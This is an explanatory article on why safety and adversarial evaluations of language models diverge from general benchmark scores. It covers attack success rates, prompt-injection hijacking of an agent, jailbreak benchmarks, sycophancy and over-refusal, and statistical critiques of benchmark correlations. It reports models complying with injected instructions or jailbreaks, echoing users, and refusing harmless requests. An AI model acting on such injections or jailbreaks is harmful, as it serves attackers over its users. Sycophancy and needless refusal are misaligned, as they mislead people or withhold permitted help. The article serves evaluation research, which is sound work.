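# Why safety and adversarial evaluations of language models can diverge from general benchmark scores

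## What do general benchmarks, preference ratings and safety tests each measure?

Developers, buyers and governments judge language models largely by test scores. A general benchmark measures how well a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a program scoring its answers for correctness. A preference rating records which of two answers people like better. A safety evaluation checks whether a model avoids harmful, dishonest or unauthorised behaviour. It is adversarial when someone chose or searched for the inputs to make the model fail.

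Models that score well on one general benchmark usually score well on others, and average human preference ratings track these scores fairly well. Safety scores follow this pattern less consistently. In the largest published comparison, about half the safety benchmarks correlated with general ability, others did not, and on a few, more capable models tended to score worse.

### One model, three tests

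*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark with 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, some of them from practice papers for professional exams. Suppose the developer of an imagined chat model, Model C, starts with this benchmark. A program compares each answer with the key, and Model C gets 70% right. Every model is tested on the same questions, and nobody chose them with Model C in mind.

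Next, Model C goes onto Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only afterwards. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model m a strength ξ and assumes that

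P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. Visitors choose what to ask and judge the answers. They rarely ask anything dangerous; a moderation filter flagged about 3% of requests.

A win on the Arena also doesn't mean that the answer was good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so voters became harder to satisfy without changing the ranking. A preference rating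 compares a model with other models, whereas a safety test usually checks each answer against a set standard.

For the third test, the developer sends Model C a set of harmful requests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, ran 24 models of 2023 and 2024 through five collections of this general kind, among them 100 plainly unsafe prompts and the 321 prompts of a benchmark called HarmBench. For most of the collections two other language models graded each response, and the average of their grades became the score. (One collection, a test of social bias, is multiple choice with an answer key, so in format it is much closer to MMLU than to the other four.)

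Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench requests altered by an automated attack method, and safety scores were 25.9% worse on average than on the original requests. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.60, below GPT-4o mini, which fell from 0.85 to 0.77. These models are old, but the example shows why a safety score measured without an attack can't replace one measured with an attack, even when the underlying requests are the same.

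### Average case, worst case and the attack success rate

MMLU and Arena results average a model's performance over ordinary inputs, so a few terrible answers barely change them. A model's worst-case performance is its lowest score on any input an attacker could send. Testers can't try every input, so they report how far a particular attacker got, which gives only an optimistic estimate of the worst case.

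How optimistic a safety test's result is depends on the attacker. A static attack set is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model under test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing attacks with new ones that CAISI's testers and British colleagues developed for one model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was running as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

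Percentages like these are attack success rates. In the simplest definition, an attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. In practice, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, researchers often count goals instead. A goal is one harmful request or one scenario, and it may count as reached if any of many attempts succeeds. If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

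1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number of responses per request in one study, even though the model is no weaker. In CAISI's tests, repeating each attack 25 times had a smaller effect, raising the average success rate over five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%.

The gap is even starker in current models, because so few individual attempts succeed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported tests of its Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, where an automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts per scenario. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 27 scenarios.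 The actual number was 13, so the weakness is probably concentrated in particular scenarios.

To compare two attack success rates, readers need to know at least who attacked, how many tries they had, and whether each rate is the share of tries that succeeded or the share of goals the attacker achieved. It also matters who judged success.

### Ability and propensity

A model may not do something because it can't (ability) or because it tends not to (propensity). In the same Anthropic tests, testers asked models to run a manipulative political campaign on simulated social media. A version of Claude Opus 5 with reduced training against harmful behaviour scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version that was released refused to take part. The released version could presumably have done much of the work. A test that records only whether harm happened would give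 the same result for this refusal as for a much weaker model's failed attempt.

The two also have different shapes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing, where the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

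P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

so that success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, and both miss the best option. In experiments on six families of models, which the researchers pushed towards one extreme or the other, propensity and ability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

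Refusal plausibly works the same way. A model that refuses too little helps with harmful requests, and one that refuses too much turns down harmless ones, which is known as over-refusal. One of the collections in *HELM Safety* checks for both, and its harmless prompts include the question of how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a piece of software. The best amount of refusal is somewhere in the middle, so it would be odd to expect refusal to rise steadily with general ability.

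### Correlation, with five invented models

Claims about whether safety follows general ability are claims about how the two correlate across models. The invented table below compares Model C with four competitors on a general benchmark and four safety tests. Higher scores on the safety tests mean a safer model.

| Model | General score | Rising test | Falling test | Humped test | Developer test |
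|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 52 | 88 | 75 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 85 | 80 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| E | 90 | 83 | 57 | 60 | 40 |
| Pearson r with general score | | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation with general score | | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| r² | | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages,

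r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.87 for the rising test, rather than 1, because Model E lies far above the line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks (worst, second worst and so on). It is 1 for the rising test because the test and the general score put the models in the same order. Researchers who compare benchmarks often prefer ranks, because scores flatten out as models approach 100% and the relation between two tests stops being a straight line.

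The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Squaring removes the sign, so the general scores predict the falling test exactly as well as the rising one, even though a strong negative correlation may be bad news about safety. Without the general scores, the best single guess for every model's rising-test result is the average, 60, with a typical error of about 12 points. Using the general scores reduces that error to about 6 points. The typical errors are the same for the falling test. For a sixth model with a general score of 85, the lines predict 71 on the rising test and 69 on the falling one, and there is no reason to trust one forecast less than the other.

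The last two columns both have zero correlation with the general score, but for different reasons. On the humped test, models with middling general scores do best, so anyone who knows the shape of the curve can work out the safety score from the general score. On the developer test, the general score is useless for predicting the safety score. But if B and D come from a company that trains hard against attacks and the other models don't, knowing which company made a model is enough to predict its result.

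Saying that a safety score is "uncorrelated with general ability" rules out only one kind of relationship with one predictor. Saying that it is "impossible to predict" is a much stronger claim, because it means that no available information would help, and a correlation coefficient can't establish that. Five models are also too few to establish much. If their order on a safety test were pure chance, it would match or exactly reverse their general ranking one time in 60.

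### From many benchmarks to one capabilities score

Models that score well on one general benchmark tend to score well on others. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlations are nearly as high between fields as within them. Part of the reason is that newer models, trained with more computing power, beat older ones at almost everything, so a comparison spanning 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations almost regardless of what the tests contain. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that laboratories optimise for the benchmarks they know about.

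When many scores agree this well, one number can replace them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computes such a number using a method that later sections rely on. It starts with a grid of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to mean 0 and variance 1. It then gives each benchmark a weight, with the squared weights adding up to 1, chosen so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible across models. Those weights are the first principal component, and a model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. With 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models, the component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

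That percentage mostly reflects the correlations between the benchmarks, rather than a discovery about the nature of intelligence. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With k = 12 and the mean correlation of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues report between their benchmarks, the share is 70.2%.

The share of variance explained by a single factor depends on the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, using a closely related method. Krakauer gets 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, he finds 92% for models from the year to March 2024 but only 64% for those since September 2024. The later group has only four models, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline. On a broader but less complete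 collection, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains about half the variance. Single scales are still in use. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind its current index, which covers 264 models.

It is not settled why one component dominates. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which a single ability lifts every score, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many skills because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark data. The difference matters for safety because, under the contingent explanation, a safety score would rise with the others only where developers had also worked on safety.

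Ren and colleagues test this kind of link by calculating each safety benchmark's "capabilities correlation", which is its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score across models. Where necessary, they first reverse the safety scores so that higher means safer. They count a correlation below 0.4 as low, and treat values near 0.675, the average correlation among general benchmarks, as a sign that the safety benchmark largely measures general ability. A negative correlation means that more capable models score as less safe. A low correlation means that the benchmark measures something other than general ability, which could be a distinct safety property or little more than noise.

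## What did the comparison of 160 benchmarks with human ratings find about safety?

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmark scores with human preference ratings of the same models. For most kinds of prompt, models with better benchmark scores also got better ratings, but for prompts about safety they got worse ones. This is very weak evidence that general ability and safety diverge, because the study covers only four models, all from one family, and using many benchmarks does not make up for having so few models.

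### Who rated what

The four models are the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta trained in 2023. They have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers, most of them at Meta, chose this family because its models differ in little besides size.

Paid annotators compared each Llama model with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the same period. For each pair of conversations, one from each model, they marked on a scale from 1 to 7 which they preferred and how strongly. At least three people judged each pair. In total, 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. Averaging the ratings by topic gave each Llama model 55 human scores. Three of the topics concern safety: Adversarial Dishonesty, Adversarial Harmfulness, and Safety.

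The 160 benchmark scores come from far fewer than 160 benchmarks. Each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts separately, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counts four times because the researchers graded it in four ways. MMLU and two other collections, BIG-Bench Hard and AGI Eval, supply about 100 of the 160 scores.

Pairing every benchmark score with every human score gives 8,800 correlations, each calculated from four data points. The researchers used Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, and all three gave similar results.

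Human ratings correlated strongly and positively with benchmark scores across broad areas such as factual questions, but not in every individual category. Ratings in the three safety categories correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so the Llama models that did better on the benchmarks tended to do worse against GPT-3.5 on safety prompts. Ratings in two other categories, Language Assistance and Open Question Answering, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The Open Question Answering result surprised the researchers because some of their benchmarks test exactly that.

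To explain the safety result, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may overstep more easily in these categories, or that the safety tests may not be very good, citing Ren and colleagues for the second possibility. But poor tests are an odd explanation for a negative correlation. Ren and colleagues object mainly to safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general ability, and a test that measured only noise would have a correlation of about zero over many models. Noise can easily produce a strong negative correlation only when the sample is tiny, as it is here.

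### How often four points line up by chance

Each test is a list of four results. To calculate Pearson's r for two tests, we subtract each test's average from its results and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. Pearson's r is then the sum of the products of the matching results.

The four numbers in each test's list sum to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and the test can be represented as a point in three-dimensional space. The squares of the four numbers sum to 1, so the point lies on a sphere of radius 1. If one test is at the north pole, r is the other test's height above the equator, from 1 at the north pole to −1 at the south pole.

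If the two tests are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, the other test is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. Archimedes proved that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so every height, and therefore every correlation, is equally likely too. With four models, a correlation near −0.95 is then just as probable as one near 0.

In general, for n models, the probability density of r when nothing is going on is proportional to

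(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

With four models, the exponent is zero and the curve is flat. As the number of models increases, the curve develops a peak around zero, and large correlations quickly become rare.

| Models compared | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.5 | Beyond ±0.8 | Beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 26 | 0.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

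A correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 26 models, the number of chat models Ren and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.39 is enough.

The flat curve also weakens the case that benchmarks can predict human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues report that every human category correlates, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, and they take this as a promising sign. But a category of random numbers would probably do the same, because each of its 160 correlations would have an even chance of being stronger than 0.5.

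### Why 160 benchmarks don't make up for four models

The 160 benchmarks are far from separate, so chance is a more plausible explanation for their disagreement with the safety ratings than it would be if they were. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for the same four sizes of model. In the table below, the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard scores are from before chat training, and the last two columns are for the chat models. TruthfulQA measures how often a model's answers are both true and informative, and ToxiGen measures how often it produces toxic text.

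| Model size | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | TruthfulQA (higher is better) | ToxiGen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.3 | 32.6 | 57.04% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 54.8 | 39.4 | 62.18% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 62.6 | 44.1 | 67.20% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 68.9 | 51.2 | 64.14% | 0.01% |

Over these four sizes, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard correlate at 0.99, so any safety rating must have similar correlations with both. If a rating correlates with MMLU at −0.9, its correlation with BIG-Bench Hard must lie between −0.95 and −0.84, so the second correlation adds almost no information.

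Most benchmark scores rise with model size, so the many negative correlations mostly reflect a single observation, that the bigger Llama 2 models tended to get worse ratings on safety prompts.

The agreement among the three safety categories is some evidence that the pattern isn't chance. If all 55 human scores were random, about three would have a correlation with model size below −0.9, but there would be no reason for those three to be the ones about safety. Still, the three categories aren't independent tests. If the 7-billion-parameter model happened to be more cautious than the others, it would probably do better in all three.

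There could be many reasons. Meta trained each size separately, and it held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it hadn't had enough time to red-team it (attack it in search of weaknesses). With only one model at each size, we can't distinguish a quirk in one model's safety training from an effect of size.

### Three patterns from four models

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for structure in the whole grid of correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a grid of numbers into a sum of simple patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. For Pearson's correlation, only three singular values were above zero, which the researchers interpret as three underlying dimensions. The largest is general ability, and the others capture subtler differences, including one between safety and everything else.

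But any four models would give three patterns at most. Each test is a point with three coordinates, and each correlation comes from multiplying the coordinates of two tests. The grid C is therefore a product,

C = A Bᵀ,

where A lists three coordinates for each of the 160 benchmark scores and B lists three for each of the 55 human scores. A grid built this way can't contain more than three patterns. Replace every score in the study with a random number and the answer would still be three.

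The researchers point out that having four models limits the number of patterns to four. Subtracting the averages lowers that limit to three. The limit of three doesn't apply to Kendall's correlation, which doesn't use averages. It counts how many of the six possible pairs of models are in the same order on two tests, and it gave four non-zero values on the same data.

The relative sizes of the patterns could still be informative, and the largest, as expected, follows the general rise with model size. The smaller ones are harder to trust. In the main pattern, the ratings for Adversarial Dishonesty fall into a small group with a benchmark on detecting hate speech and chemistry questions from China's college entrance exam. The link to hate speech makes some sense, but there is no clear reason for the link to chemistry. With four models, some tests will be grouped together by chance.

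### Predicting the fourth model from the other three

If benchmarks could predict human ratings, developers could save a lot of money on annotators. To test whether benchmarks can do this, Schaeffer and colleagues used three of the four models to fit a linear formula that turns benchmark scores into a human rating. They then used the formula to predict the fourth model's rating, and repeated the process with each model left out in turn.

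Each formula has about 150 weights but only three ratings to fit, so infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Such formulas sometimes still predict new cases well. Here most predictions were close to the true ratings, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few models.

The predictions also call for caution because the paper plots many categories together and reports no simpler forecast for comparison. As an invented example, suppose the four models have ratings of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 on coding, and 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 on recommendations. Someone who ignores the benchmarks can predict each model's rating by averaging the other three. For coding, this gives 0.34, 0.333, 0.327 and 0.32, which ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. Yet every prediction is within 0.04 of the true rating, and on a plot of both categories the points lie close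 to the diagonal because the coding and recommendation ratings are so far apart.

Without the comparison, it is hard to say whether benchmarks did better than this in the real data. Even if they did, predicting one Llama 2 model from the others is an easy test. Most benchmark scores and most ratings change fairly steadily with size in this family, so a formula can succeed by roughly estimating the missing model's size. That also works for a safety rating that falls with size, but the same formula would predict worse safety for a more capable model from any other company, and nothing in the study supports that.

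### A preference is not a violation rate

The safety scores in this study come from comparing each model's answers with GPT-3.5's, so they don't measure how often a model answers unsafely. If both models refuse a harmful request, annotators still have to compare the refusals, perhaps on tone or on how well each is explained. Suppose two Llama models each give an unsafe answer to 4% of the safety prompts. One could still get a much lower rating than the other because of the remaining 96%, where both behave safely. Some annotators may even prefer the less safe answer.

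Touvron and colleagues did count unsafe answers. They collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 1,351 single requests and 623 longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2.

Models with similar violation rates can differ widely in overall quality. In this comparison, Falcon, an open model from another developer, had about the same violation rate as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but a much lower average rating. Its answers were usually only a sentence or two long, which left little room for harmful or useful content.

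Touvron and colleagues describe the violation rate of the Llama 2 chat models as low at every size. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises the same work as finding the 7-billion-parameter model safer than the three larger ones. So the violation counts and the preference ratings agree to some extent, and the larger models may have been slightly less safe. The gap could also be due to chance. If a model's true violation rate were 5%, the rate measured on 1,974 prompts would often be off by half a percentage point, and occasionally by a full point.

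The two automated tests in the table above don't show safety falling with size either. Truthfulness mostly rises, and its correlation with MMLU is 0.84. Toxicity barely exists at any size, but it gives a good example of how misleading a correlation can be. Scored so that higher is safer, ToxiGen correlates with MMLU at −0.70. On a chart of correlations this would look like a serious problem with larger models, when the whole difference is between no toxic outputs and two in every 10,000. (Over four models, chance produces a correlation at least this strong 30% of the time anyway.)

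### What a single family leaves out

Choosing models that differ mainly in size leaves fewer other explanations for the results. It also removes differences between developers, which can be very large for safety.

Wang and colleagues put 939 questions that a responsible model shouldn't simply answer to six models from 2023. Among the three with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers, Vicuna gave 52 and ChatGLM2 gave 85. GPT-4, by far the most capable of the six, gave 23. A model's size would not have helped predict these results, and its general ability would have helped little. Wang and colleagues note that their test can't detect over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would come first.

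The differences between families are just as large in newer work. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions to a robot that looks after patients. Models complied in 6.3% to 98.1% of scenarios. The average was 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama. All 17 Llama models complied more than 60% of the time, so a study of Llama models alone would have missed most of the range. Llama 2 was the safest model in the test by Wang and colleagues, so a family that does well on one safety test may not do well on another.

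Two studies from 2025 give some support to Schaeffer and colleagues' other finding, that benchmarks agree with ordinary preferences. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people compared models on 47 questions on subjects such as reasoning, writing and mathematics. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 with a benchmark of Estonian exam questions and at 0.80 with one on word definitions. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a rank correlation above 0.80 between Basque benchmarks and human ratings of models' answers. Neither comparison includes safety ratings, so neither tests the negative correlations.

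The Basque study also found some large negative correlations between the human ratings and certain English and Spanish benchmarks. The researchers attribute them to a trade-off in which models that improved in Basque got worse in other languages. These correlations came from how those particular models were trained, and don't mean that being good at English makes a model bad at Basque. The negative correlations for safety in the four Llama 2 models could also come from how those models were trained.

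## Which kinds of safety test rise with general ability, and which do not?

Scores on safety tests with correct answers, such as questions about ethics, tend to rise with general ability. Scores on tests of how a model behaves under flattery, pressure or attack mostly don't, and some fall. The main evidence is *Safetywashing*, in which Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with general ability across 26 chat models. That sample is large enough to avoid the worst problems of the four-model Llama 2 study, but all 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies cover newer models but fewer kinds of test.

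### How the 26 models ranked

The table below gives capabilities correlations for 11 of the safety tests. Ren and colleagues calculated them separately for the 26 chat models and for 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For the base models, the capabilities score captures 78.3% of the variance in the general benchmarks.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
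|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from sentences that fooled older models | 0.815 | 0.745 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a language model judge rates highly | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| AdvGLUE | Classifying sentences correctly despite typos and rewording | 0.655 | – |
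| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting one kind of automated attack | −0.284 | −0.615 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks that people wrote | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting attacks that a language model wrote | −0.428 | −0.787 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.875 | −0.925 |

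WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Its correlation in the last row is negative because Ren and colleagues reverse the score, so that fewer correct answers count as safer. Without the reversal, its correlation with the capabilities score would be 0.875, higher than MMLU's 0.832. So WMDP is a general knowledge test on a dangerous subject, and it doesn't show whether a model would share dangerous information.

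Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general ability. The main part of their paper reports 22 correlations with general ability for language models, of which ten are above 0.4, six are between −0.4 and 0.4, and six are below −0.4. But the ten include some tests that few people would call safety tests. One is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, included because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise very capable models. Without GPQA, the reading test QuALITY, and the two measures of human preference (MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena), the share above 0.4 falls to six out of 18, or a third.

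The jailbreak results are less certain than they look. Only the TAP correlation is statistically significant, which with 26 models requires a correlation of about 0.39 in either direction. For GCG, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.1, which is compatible with no relationship or a clear decline but rules out a strong rise like the one for ETHICS. The true uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent. They come from only eight developers, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

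Scores on the three jailbreak sets have an even weaker link to training compute. Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for 21 of the chat models, and the correlations range from −0.23 to −0.09. Scores on ETHICS, ANLI, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench all correlate with compute at about 0.8 or higher.

### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge may rise with general ability while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each test's scores relate to ability.

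The cleanest illustration is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that comes in two versions. In the "disambiguated" version, a short passage contains the answer to the question, so a careful reader will get it right. In the "ambiguous" version the passage doesn't settle the matter, and the model should say so rather than fall back on a stereotype. The topics and format are the same, but the first version correlates with general ability at 0.768 and the second at −0.373. (The second result is less stable, since it is 0.308 for base models.)

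BBQ also illustrates what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. BBQ includes disambiguated questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models. A developer could raise that score just by improving a model's reading comprehension.

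The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of questions. One version of TruthfulQA asks models to write their own answers, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Scored for truth alone, these answers correlate with general ability at 0.328. When they also have to be informative, the correlation is 0.729. (Even the direction of the TruthfulQA result has changed over the years, as models have grown.)

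Rank correlations also don't show how much scores differ. MACHIAVELLI scores barely vary across chat models, so the benchmark's correlation of −0.499 reflects the order of nearly equal scores and is not evidence that more capable models behave much worse.

### Why some adversarial tests rise

ANLI and AdvGLUE are both adversarial evaluations, yet more capable models do better on them. Both were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are far weaker than any modern chat model, and their attacks are now much less effective. AdvGLUE scores correlate with general ability at 0.655, and scores on the original, unaltered questions correlate at 0.617, so the typos and rewording that AdvGLUE adds make little difference to the correlation. A later version, AdvGLUE++, has stronger attacks aimed at newer models and a lower correlation of 0.458.

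Ren and colleagues describe the contrast with jailbreaks as one between static and dynamic attacks, but their three jailbreak sets were also static, since nobody adapted the attacks to the 26 models. So a static set can have a low correlation with general ability, though staleness may explain part of the gap. Live competitions, where people change their attacks as they go, give better evidence about adaptive attackers.

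A better explanation is that the tests define passing differently. In ANLI, the attack obscures a correct answer, and ability helps the model find it. In a jailbreak test, the model passes by refusing to do something it may be able to do. Greater ability can even lower its score, because a weak model's attempt to comply may be too poor to count as a successful attack.

The base models support this explanation. Their correlations on the three jailbreak sets run from −0.615 to −0.792, much stronger than chance would be likely to produce with 27 models. Base models have not been trained as assistants, so they have had little training to refuse, and their scores probably depend mostly on how well they can carry out a harmful request. Even on harmful requests with no attack added, the correlation is −0.655 for base models and only −0.182 for chat models. Developers train chat models to refuse,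 some much more heavily than others, which would weaken the correlation with ability.

A smaller comparison, of 26 models, separates ability from pressure more directly. It uses RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules in 14 text scenarios. RuLES scores have a correlation with general ability of 0.416 when following the rule is straightforward, 0.235 when the user's messages are unrelated to the rule, and 0.161 when the user tries to trick the model into breaking it. With so few models, these differences could be chance, but they are in the expected order.

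### Two scores for calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 70% confident, for example, it should be right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues tried two standard calibration scores and found that one closely tracks a model's accuracy and the other mostly doesn't. This difference follows from the formulas for the two scores.

Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence c, and answers it gives with that confidence are right a fraction a of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For these answers it equals

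a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term on the right, (c − a)², measures miscalibration. The second, a(1 − a), is the refinement term, which depends only on the model's accuracy and not on whether its confidence is justified. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The other score, root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, averages only the first term and takes the square root.

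Consider two invented models, each of which always reports the same confidence. Lower is better on both scores.

| Model | Confidence | Share of answers right | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| Overconfident model | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The modest model is perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident model has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. The overconfident model assigns almost no chance of error to its answers, although one in ten is wrong.

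Ren and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that covers all the options in a multiple-choice question, and it also rises with accuracy. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) correlates with accuracy at 0.955. For RMS calibration error, reversed in the same way, the correlation is 0.201. This correlation varies by dataset and rises to 0.479 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so calibration isn't always separate from accuracy. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

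### Can a correlation define safety research?

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models become more capable. They expect developers to keep improving general ability whatever safety researchers do, so a safety property that rises with it will probably improve anyway. They also recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation.

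The request for reporting is easy to accept, since reporting takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with BBQ. But Ren and colleagues also define AI safety research in machine learning by goals that can be empirically separated from general progress in capabilities. There are several reasons to doubt that a correlation can support that definition.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can have a low correlation with general ability and still be a poor benchmark. Work on a property can also be worthwhile when the correlation is high, because the correlation compares different models, whereas a safety technique changes a particular model. A method that made one model more truthful without making it more capable would improve safety, even if truthfulness and ability usually rise together. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the property improves enough. If the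 rate of unsafe answers fell steadily from 40% in the weakest model to 10% in the strongest, the correlation would be perfect, but the strongest model would still give unsafe answers 10% of the time.

The definition also has the odd consequence that successful research can stop a problem from counting as a safety problem. If someone found a reliable defence against jailbreaks and every leading developer adopted it, the most capable models would become the hardest to attack. The correlation between capability and robustness would turn positive, and robustness would no longer count as a safety problem. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could then move on to something else. That is sensible as funding advice, but the definition makes the boundary of the field depend on which models exist.

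Researchers could instead hold the model fixed and test whether a technique makes it safer. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have ignored norms like this before. Early work on how accurately image classifiers label damaged pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks that are hard to misuse, but it doesn't make properties linked to capability any less relevant to safety.

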